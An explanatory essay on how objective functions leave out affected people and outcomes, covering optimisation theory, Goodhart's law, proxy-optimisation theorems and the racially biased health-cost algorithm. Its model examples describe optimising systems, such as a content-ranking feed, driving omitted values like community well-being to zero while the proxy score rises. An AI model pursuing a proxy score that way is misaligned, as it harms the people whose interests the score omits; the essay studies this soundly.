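# How objective functions leave out affected people and outcomes

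## What an objective function contains and where things drop out of it

An objective function is the quantity that a designer builds a system to maximise or minimise. For example, a route planner minimises travel time, and a shop's pricing software may maximise revenue. In machine learning, it is called loss when a model learns from data and reward when a program learns by trial and error. One number cannot include everything that matters to everyone a decision affects, so whoever chooses an objective function also chooses what to leave out. Economists, management scholars, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied which people and outcomes are left out, how this happens, and what anyone can do about it.

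### The parts of an optimisation problem

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the standard form of an optimisation problem. The decision variable, x, is what the decision-maker can change. The objective, f, assigns a single number to each possible x. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable x must meet, written as g(x) ≤ 0 or h(x) = 0. The solution is the x with the highest f(x) among those that meet the constraints, or the lowest if the aim is to minimise. For a commuter, the decision variable is the route and departure time, the objective is minutes on the road, and a constraint is arriving before nine.

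The optimiser is whatever carries out the search, whether a person working by hand, a piece of software or the procedure that trains a model. Laufer and colleagues' machine-learning example is fitting a straight line to data. The decision variables are the line's slope and intercept, the objective is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the observations, and there are no constraints. The same idea applies to larger models, which have far more variables.

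Most objectives are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about, as a daily step count stands in for fitness. A subset proxy includes some of the things that matter and leaves out the rest, like a restaurant rating that covers taste and price but not how the owner treats the kitchen staff. That treatment is an omitted attribute, a feature of the world that matters to someone but does not appear in the objective. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task behind it, so the proxy is the system's objective.

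A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For a spam filter, it might be a user's click on the "report spam" button.

A system's direct stakeholders use or run it, and its indirect stakeholders are affected by it without doing either. With a doorbell camera, the householder is a direct stakeholder and the neighbour whose front path it films is an indirect one. LaCroix makes a similar distinction, but calls the people who build, deploy, profit from or use a system "shareholders" and the people it affects "stakeholders". He expects the most serious failures where the two groups contain different people.

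### Four delivery plans

Suppose a parcel firm has to choose among four plans. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Cost per parcel (euros) | Households woken at night | CO2 per 100 parcels (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 400 | 30 |
| B | 2.10 | 40 | 28 |
| C | 2.40 | 20 | 12 |
| D | 2.45 | 60 | 26 |

If the firm minimises cost per parcel, it gets plan A. The calculation doesn't use the last two columns, so the answer would be the same if they were deleted, or if the 400 were 4,000 or 4. Anything that does not change an optimiser's score has no effect on which plan it selects.

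Giving an outcome a weight of zero is a fairly extreme position, though whoever built the spreadsheet may not see it that way. Compared with plan B, plan A saves ten cents a parcel and wakes 360 more households. Someone who had considered both figures might defend choosing plan A. But the cost-minimising rule would still select plan A if it saved only a tenth of a cent a parcel, however many more households it woke.

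The rule ignores sleep, but it doesn't reward waking people up. If a cheaper depot brought plan B down to 1.95 euros, the same rule would select B, and 360 households would sleep through the night because B had become the cheapest plan. Nor does an omission spoil every comparison. Plan C beats plan D in all three columns, and cost alone already ranks it higher. What happens to an omitted attribute depends on how it varies with the score. Where quiet costs money, minimising cost will tend to sacrifice quiet, and theorists have proved that under certain conditions optimisation pushes omitted attributes down as far as they can go.

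### Early warnings

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagines a machine that learns military strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

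Wiener's warning applies only to machinery that acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in. In that case, he says, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If a machine is slower and has an off switch, people can often stop it before a badly specified purpose does much harm, provided someone is watching the right things.

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were then choosing monetary targets, and each picked the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and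 the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart remarked that a steady pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (repeated in Goodhart, 2006). *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

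The delivery example can be explained without Goodhart's law, although people often class omitted outcomes under it and the two do overlap. Goodhart described a relationship that held until someone used it for control, and the people being controlled changed their behaviour to meet the target. No such relationship breaks down in the parcel firm. Cost per parcel measures cost just as well after the decision as before it, but it left out the households from the start.

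The management scholar Steven Kerr published the third of these early texts in 1975 and revised it twenty years later. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) collects examples of systems that reward one thing while the people who run them hope for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. Kerr also reports that in Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 incapacity proceedings begun and completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. This suggests that the fees influenced the verdicts but doesn't establish it, since Kerr gives no comparison with a county that paid the same fee for either finding.

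Kerr argues that parts of a job get left out because managers like simple, quantifiable standards and reward the work that everyone can see. For example, publications are easier to show than teaching, and baskets are easier to count than passes.

In most of these examples, the party that set the objective also suffers from it. The factory owner goes bankrupt, the central bank loses control of inflation, and the university ends up with neglected classrooms, so each has a reason to notice the problem and correct it. But in Broward County, the person who faces the hearing has no say over the fee schedule. Similarly, the parcel firm got the cheapest plan, which is what it wanted, and the loss falls on 400 households that may not be its customers. No figure that the firm looks at will get worse.

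### Four ways of dropping out

An objective function can leave out people and outcomes even when someone has tried to include them. This can happen in four distinct ways, and a fix for one often does nothing for another.

The label may measure the wrong thing. Laufer and colleagues describe an algorithm, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and co-workers, that helps to allocate health services to 200 million Americans a year. Its developers trained it to predict future health costs, although its purpose was to find patients with health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, and the risk scores systematically recommended fewer of them for medical resources. The parcel firm would make a similar but less serious mistake if it used the driver's "delivered" scan as its label for good service, because a driver can scan a parcel as delivered even after leaving it out in the rain.

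People can also drop out in the arithmetic, when the data include them but nothing that happens to them can change the score. Suppose the firm reads about sleep and adopts a rule that no plan may wake more than 500 households. All four plans pass, so the 400 households under plan A are now in the firm's data but still have no influence on the score. Averages can have a similar effect when a small gain for many people offsets a large loss to a few.

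Costs may also fall outside the model's boundary. Economists call such a cost an externality when it falls on someone who takes no part in the decision and whose interests are not counted in it. Laufer and colleagues give the example of people living downstream of a polluting factory, who may not even know about the pollution. All the CO2 emissions in the delivery table are externalities. The firm's accounts record what it pays for fuel, but nobody is billed for the effects of burning it.

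Finally, people and outcomes can drop out when an objective uses behaviour to measure welfare. The firm might measure disturbed sleep by counting complaints, which would miss everyone who does not know whom to ring or has given up ringing. Kerr describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its payments for surgery partly by the letters of complaint it received. Policyholders wrote in angrily when the company paid too little but mostly kept quiet when it paid too much, so the letters were a poor measure of accuracy. New staff in some sections soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

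These routes can overlap. If a firm uses a complaint count as the label for a model, it has two problems at once. Still, a better label doesn't help people outside the model, and widening the model does little for people whose numbers a threshold then removes.

### Where each choice is made

Laufer and colleagues divide optimisation into modelling, measurement, computing and application. Omissions can occur at any of these steps, not only in modelling, when somebody writes down the objective.

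Modelling fixes the objective, the decision variable and the constraints, and much depends on who takes part. In one toy example, a board without union representatives pays out the company's earnings as dividends, whereas a board with them might put more into wages. The decision variable matters as much as the objective here, although it gets less attention. The parcel firm compares four plans, and if daytime delivery to lockers is not one of them, no objective can select it. Constraints can protect people whom the objective leaves out. A cap of 50 households would rule out plans A and D, and minimising cost would then give plan B.

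At the measurement stage, someone decides what to record and how. A public-transport model may reduce a bus to its capacity, route and fuel level. A logistics firm may assume a fixed fuel-efficiency figure for each truck so that it doesn't have to measure the effect of speed or traffic lights. This is reasonable for planning refuelling stops, but if the firm later uses the same figure to calculate CO2 emissions, a plan full of stop-start city driving will look cleaner than it is. Even a value included in the objective can therefore have much less influence on the result because of how it is measured. Poor labels and misleading measures of behaviour also arise mostly at this stage.

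Constraints can drop out even at the computing stage, which looks neutral. Real problems are often too hard to solve exactly, so engineers use relaxation, which replaces the problem with an easier one. For a minimisation, the easier problem must allow every decision the original allowed, and may allow more. For each decision the original allowed, the new objective must be no higher than the original one. Dropping the cap of 50 households is a relaxation, and it brings plan A back.

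Engineers also use approximation algorithms, which guarantee a result within some factor α of the best one. If that factor is 1.05, plan A at 2.00 euros and plan B at 2.10 both qualify as good enough. The guarantee covers only cost, so which plan the code reaches first may determine whether 400 households wake up or 40. It is hard to say how often this hurts anyone, because Laufer and colleagues describe the risk in general terms and document no cases of harm.

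Application is the step from "this plan has the best score" to "we should do this". Calling the plan "optimal" does much to make that step seem justified. Laufer and colleagues observe that replacing "minimise" with "maximise" gives an answer that is just as optimal but as bad as possible, which in the delivery table is plan D. They also argue that any decision can be made optimal by narrowing the options enough and framing the objective to suit. A director who settled on plan A months ago can therefore have a model built afterwards that makes plan A optimal.

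### Careless and deliberate omission

Laufer and colleagues call an omission careless when the designers fail to think properly about the consequences of their choices, and deliberate when they do think about them and then choose to ignore or conceal them. In their example, a maker of custom shirts minimises the cost of its textiles, and the solution might move its orders to a new factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if the designer did not know about the conditions and deliberate if the designer did, but the written optimisation problem is identical in both cases.

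The parcel firm may have left out night noise because it never thought about it, or because it commissioned a survey, disliked the results and deleted the column. Either way the objective is "minimise cost per parcel", so the formula can't show which happened, though minutes of meetings, emails and earlier drafts of the model might. The difference matters for blame, and probably for the remedy as well, since a better checklist could help a firm that overlooked the noise but would do little to change one that left it out deliberately. Laufer and colleagues accept that neither carelessness nor malice explains some harms, because consequences that are far in the future or arise from apparent anomalies can be too hard to foresee.

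They call the knowing version of the shirt-maker's omission malicious, which seems too sweeping. Useful models have to leave things out, as they say themselves, and a designer can do so knowingly, openly and for a decent reason. Boettger and Greer (1994) make a related reply to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks foolish on its own may be part of how a sophisticated organisation copes. On that view, a parcel firm whose planners minimise cost while a separate team sets limits on night-time noise has not necessarily forgotten anybody. This defence is reasonable, but it needs checking case by case, because the second team has to exist and be able to stop plan A.

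## Why optimisation drives omitted attributes down

The parcel firm's cost rule selected the plan that was worst for both noise and CO2. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote more generally that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He likened this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for instead of what he wanted. Omitted attributes usually fall because keeping them high uses resources that could go towards raising the score.

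### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses this reason as a small mathematical model. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's true value, U(s), rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The machine's objective is a subset proxy, meaning that it depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. It rises with each of those J attributes.

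The machine can reach only feasible states, which are those where C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared budget of money, time or attention. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine starts from the present state and moves through feasible states until its proxy score approaches the highest that any feasible state allows. The results hold for any route, however inefficient, as long as the machine eventually approaches that score.

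Consider a system that ranks content for users. Its true value is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the model requires the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. Because of the squaring, each extra unit of an attribute uses more of that 100 than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for a proxy made of ad revenue and engagement quality.

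Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the feed starts chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. The table uses their formulas with an invented starting point, a minimum of 0 for each attribute, and a proxy that adds the first two attributes.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
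| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| True value at its highest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| True value back where it began | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its highest | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, a small rise in ad revenue lowers diversity by only a seventh as much, which is a good trade. When all four attributes are at 5, the rise and the fall are equal. By the time the feed reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), the same small rise in ad revenue lowers diversity by seven times as much, and the machine still makes the trade because diversity isn't in its objective. Raising the proxy by the last 0.14, a gain of 1 per cent, lowers true value by almost 1.9.

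Someone watching only the proxy would see it improve steadily from 2 to 14.14. Even a careful audit of all four attributes would have produced a favourable result if done early enough. Because the worst damage comes at the end, some researchers propose stopping the search early, changing the proxy along the way, or using quantilisers. These choose among many high-scoring options instead of taking the top one.

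### Why omitted attributes reach the floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose the feed has settled with content diversity at 0.5, half a unit above its floor. Cutting diversity to 0.4 would free a little of the budget without changing the proxy, which doesn't include diversity. Using that freed budget to increase ad revenue would raise the proxy. So the feed had not reached the highest proxy score and can't have settled there. The same argument works for any omitted attribute above its floor.

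The proof requires that lowering the omitted attribute frees some of the budget, and that even a tiny amount of freed budget can raise the proxy a little. The second condition may fail when there are only a few options. The parcel firm has only four plans and cannot swap a little sleep for a little money, so its cheapest plan need not be its noisiest. A ranking system with thousands of adjustable settings is probably much closer to the model.

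Because the proof makes no reference to true value, the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, can extend the theorem to measures that nobody values for their own sake. For example, a council that cares about how much children read might fund its libraries according to the number of visits. If visits and reading compete for the same budget, maximising visits reduces reading to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before. Neth suggests that this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimisation, as Goodhart had noticed with money and inflation.

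Theorem 1 describes where the process ends but not how long it takes, and it does not establish that the end is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result may not be suboptimal, since people might be content with an attribute at its minimum.

### When the damage has no limit

Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which maximising a proxy can push true value arbitrarily low. For each level of true value u, the condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u, ignoring the attributes' floors. If this set is compact for every u, then for any u, any subset proxy and any omitted attribute, maximising the proxy brings true value down to u or lower if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

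A set of points is compact if it includes its edges and does not go on forever in any direction. In this model, compactness means that moving in a straight line from a state worth at least u eventually either exceeds the budget or reaches a state worth less than u. Gains in one attribute therefore cannot make up indefinitely for losses in another.

Neth has a simpler example with only two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Neither attribute can rise above about 4.32, because 2^4.32 is about 20. Neither can fall very far, then, if true value is to stay at or above a given level, so the set of feasible states that meet that level is compact. If beauty has a floor of 0, maximising happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25. A floor of −10 leads to about (4.32, −10), with a true value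 of −5.7, and a floor of −100 gives −95.7. Lowering the floor from 0 raises happiness by at most about 0.07, but there is no limit to how much beauty can be lost.

The general proof follows the same steps. By compactness, one of the feasible states with utility at least u has the highest proxy score among them. Lowering an omitted attribute from that state frees resources to raise the proxy score, which is possible if the attribute's floor is low enough. The new state has a higher proxy score than every feasible state with utility at least u. A machine that approaches the highest feasible proxy score must therefore end up in a state with utility below u.

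Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a common situation in which compactness holds. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value it adds per unit of budget, or (∂U/∂s)/(∂C/∂s). Compactness follows if sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, value and cost are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute, and an extra unit always costs at least some minimum amount. The main requirement is diminishing returns, which most goods have (a tenth coat, for example, is worth less than the first).

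In the content feed example, the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but this is not quite right. The model requires the budget formula to rise with each attribute, but the formula squares the attributes, and the square falls as an attribute rises from −3 to 0. The formula therefore meets the requirement only when every attribute is at 0 or above.

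### Neth's objections and the balance conditions

Neth objects that Theorem 2 proves harm only if floors are low, which they may not be. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total of 4. Maximising happiness raises it to 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0, so the total rises slightly, because beauty had only two units to lose. If both start at 3, for a total of 6, the same process lowers the total. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

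His other objection is that compactness excludes every value function with a lower limit. If no state could be worth less than −50, every feasible state would be worth at least −50. Feasible states extend downwards without limit once the floors are set aside, so the set of feasible states worth at least −50 would not be compact and the theorem would not apply. Neth illustrates this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that maps every total to a value between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged and the proxy still leads to a poor state, but compactness fails.

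Both objections seem right. They weaken the claim that a subset proxy eventually does unlimited harm, though a proxy can be a bad choice long before that. Neth's own conditions concern this more modest claim and are easier to check.

One of them, which he calls Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its floor, so the resulting state can't be the best one. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance because its best feasible state, about (3.32, 3.32) with a true value of 6.64, has the omitted attribute above its floor.

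Missing the best possible state is a minor problem if things still improve, so Neth adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), since no feasible state with beauty at 0 has a value above 4.25, and it fails at (2, 2).

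Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. It fails for the content feed's starting point, because a feed with no diversity, or one with no community well-being, would be worth 17.3 if it had 5.77 of everything else. Optimising the proxy still does harm, because it removes both attributes and leaves the feed worth 14.1. Neth's informal version of the condition, that minimising everything outside the proxy makes things worse, does cover the feed.

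Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also assume less about value than Compactness, which depends on the sizes of differences in true value. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance needs only agreement about which states are best. This helps a theory about harm to people, because it is usually much easier to defend a ranking of outcomes than a figure for how much worse one is than another.

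Where numbers are available, Neth measures the damage by comparing the state the proxy leads to with two others. Ideal proxy loss is how far it falls short of the best attainable state, and actual proxy loss is how far it falls short of the starting state. For the content feed they are 5.9 and 1.9. If the designers add content diversity to the proxy, the feed ends at 5.77 for each of the three included attributes and 0 for community well-being, for a total value of 17.3. Ideal loss falls to 2.7, and the actual loss becomes a gain of 1.3. By the model's arithmetic, the new objective improves on the starting point, even though it is still incomplete and leaves community well-being at zero.

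Neth also interprets the model as a negotiation in which each attribute is a person bargaining over a fixed pot of resources. The omitted attributes are the people absent from the table. The settlement with the highest true value is the best one for everyone, while the proxy favours whichever is best for those present. Minimal Balance requires only that the best settlement for everyone leave at least one absent person with more than the bare minimum, which is hard to deny. Maximising the proxy leaves every absent person with the bare minimum.

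This reading fits the households on the night delivery route better than it fits beauty. But it assumes there is a correct way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, a problem Neth deliberately sets aside. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the floor, which for a person may be a legal minimum wage or death.

### Including everything with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that putting every attribute into the objective isn't enough. The paper studies "tradeoff proxies", objectives that rise with every attribute people care about but exchange one for another at different rates than people would. If human value is 2a + b and the objective is a + 2b, both rise with a and with b, but maximising the objective will tend to produce more b and less a than people would choose.

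Their result concerns Pareto-optimal states, those for which no other available state is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. If the attributes are bounded above and below, some tradeoff proxy brings human value down to a given level η or lower if and only if at least one Pareto-optimal state is worth η or less to people. The proof shows that for any Pareto-optimal state, however little people value it, someone could write an objective that rises with every attribute and is highest only at that state.

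Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. Its training has made it sensitive to the number of meals served and to customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer but nicer meals. Serving as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction is Pareto-optimal, because any improvement in satisfaction would mean fewer meals. An objective can therefore increase with satisfaction and still lead the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

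In the content feed example, the weights have to be very wrong before optimisation stops producing an overall gain, and rough weights are far better than none. If the objective includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue and engagement quality twice the weight of the others, the feed ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), worth 19.0 out of a possible 20. With seven times the weight, it ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), worth 16, so optimisation produces no overall gain. The theorem also allows for an objective that rises with all four attributes but puts everything into ad revenue, for a total of 10. That is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left two attributes out.

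Cross and colleagues prove that harmful tradeoff proxies exist but acknowledge that this doesn't make them likely. Estimating their likelihood would require some account of which objectives training tends to produce. Reaching the worst state of all is harder still, because it requires a feasible state such that no other feasible state is at least as good on every attribute or at least as bad on every attribute. They describe such cases as possible but not very natural. Including every attribute in the objective guarantees a Pareto-optimal result, so the kitchen won't waste food unless doing so improves some other attribute.

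Cross and colleagues find a related weakness in testing an objective against human judgement. In their railway example, a system controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. People rate them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that makes two trains collide, 0. An objective could match the first three ratings exactly and rate the collision 1.0. It would pass any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the cases, and maximising it would crash the trains. For worlds that vary continuously, they prove that however small an error a test allows, some objective of this kind passes it. They construct such an objective by adding a narrow spike at the worst state, which they admit is rather artificial. A low error rate is still weak reassurance, because optimisation selects the highest score even if that score is one of the few mistakes.

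### When the optimiser is a person

Economists had worked out a version of this for employees about thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from an argument over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and how burdensome the worker finds one task can depend on how much effort they put into the others. Effort corresponds to the shared budget, and measured performance to the proxy.

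They derive a formula for the best bonus rate when an employer can measure only one of two tasks. Its numerator is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. So the bonus should reflect the value of the extra test preparation minus the value of the teaching it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. If the displaced teaching is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or negative, even though higher test scores are worth having.

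In their example of a home contractor, the homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful or helpful. If the contract pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all effort into speed, and a job done with no care at all is worth nothing. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work and to divide it as the homeowner asks. The best contract of the kind they study therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

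This remedy relies on people doing some unmeasured work without reward, as Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume. A teacher on a flat salary will probably still encourage a curious child, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine has no basis for choosing between options if its score is the same whatever it does. Weakening the incentive is therefore a less complete solution for software than for staff.

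Firms' contracts give the model some support. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employ their own salespeople in one district and use independent agents in another. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how difficult managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned branches typically had no explicit bonus. The model predicts these patterns, but they show how firms pay people and do not directly measure neglected work.

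Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure ones in another. This gives some theoretical support for the parcel firm's decision to have planners minimise cost while a separate team handles night-time noise. The noise team doesn't have to choose between reducing noise and earning a bonus for cheap deliveries.

### When omission does no harm

Optimising a proxy gives no reason to reduce an omitted attribute that doesn't compete with it for anything, but the attribute can still fall by accident. The parcel firm can print its delivery notices in large or small type at the same cost, so minimising cost gives it no reason to choose either, and people with poor eyesight may get whichever was the default. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that, in the worst case, a machine could destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain in the proxy.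 To rule this out, they also have to assume that the machine doesn't waste resources.

Omitting an attribute can also be harmless if it has little room to fall. In Neth's example, maximising happiness from a start of (3, 3) led to a loss when beauty could fall to 0. If beauty has a floor of 2, the process stops at (4, 2), which is worth 6, the same as at the start. With any higher floor, up to the starting level of 3, maximising happiness leaves the world better off. A constraint can create a floor where none exists, as the parcel firm's cap of 50 households does for sleep. But someone has to think of sleep first, and the floor has to be high enough. The limit of 500 households set it too low.

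Occasionally, true value is highest when the omitted attribute is at its minimum. Neth gives a case in which true value is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and adds twice as much value, so putting the whole budget into y maximises both the proxy and true value. This is a clear exception to Minimal Balance, but it requires that one attribute always adds more value per unit of budget, no matter how much of it there already is.

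The last possibility is that raising the proxy also raises the omitted good. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative when work on one task makes the other easier, as when pupils who have mastered basic reading are easier to teach to argue. A bonus for test scores then also increases the teaching of untested skills, and the best bonus is larger than it would be otherwise. How long the proxy and the omitted good keep rising together depends on what links them. A haulier that minimises its fuel bill also cuts its CO2 emissions, because burning less diesel emits less CO2. That link is chemical and will hold under a great deal of optimisation, unless the haulier can switch to a cheaper fuel that emits more.

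## Choosing what to predict: labels and the cost of errors

The link between a predictive model's label and the outcome that label stands for often depends on how institutions treat people, so it can hold for one group and fail for another, unlike the link between diesel and CO2. A model can predict its label very accurately and still do badly at the job its users have in mind.

Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for turning a vague aim into a column in a dataset, a step that Passi and Barocas have studied. The column has construct validity if it captures the aim, an idea from the social sciences that Jacobs and Wallach have applied to algorithms. A bathroom scale, for example, measures weight accurately but has poor construct validity as a measure of fitness.

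### Cost as a label for need

The health algorithm that Laufer and colleagues mention is a well-documented case of a poor label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. The product was among the most widely used of its kind, and the figure of 200 million people a year is an industry estimate for all such tools.

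The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The label the algorithm was trained to predict was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

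The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared the predictions with the label would have found little wrong. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the patients' health and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

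The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest other reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if they often received care late.

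Even a perfect forecast of costs would therefore have ranked many Black patients below White patients who were no sicker. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent this, because the disparity was in the label.

To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients near the cut-off were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

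### What a different label changed

The 46.5 per cent figure comes from the swaps, not from a retrained model, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The swaps used each patient's actual number of illnesses, which a model would have to predict in advance.

To compare labels, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on a third of the data that they had held back. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows what patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores accounted for.

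| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The group's share of avoidable costs barely changed, falling from 18.7 to 18.2 per cent. Its share of total costs fell by about a quarter, but that matters mainly if the purpose is to find expensive patients.

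There were sensible reasons to predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted costs. But care management mostly works by preventing medical crises, and it can increase spending on primary care and help at home. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it counts an underactive thyroid the same as heart failure and includes only diagnosed conditions. The new label may therefore still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

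Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

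### After the study

New York's financial and health regulators soon wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes UnitedHealth's response to the study, in which the company welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the criticism was that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

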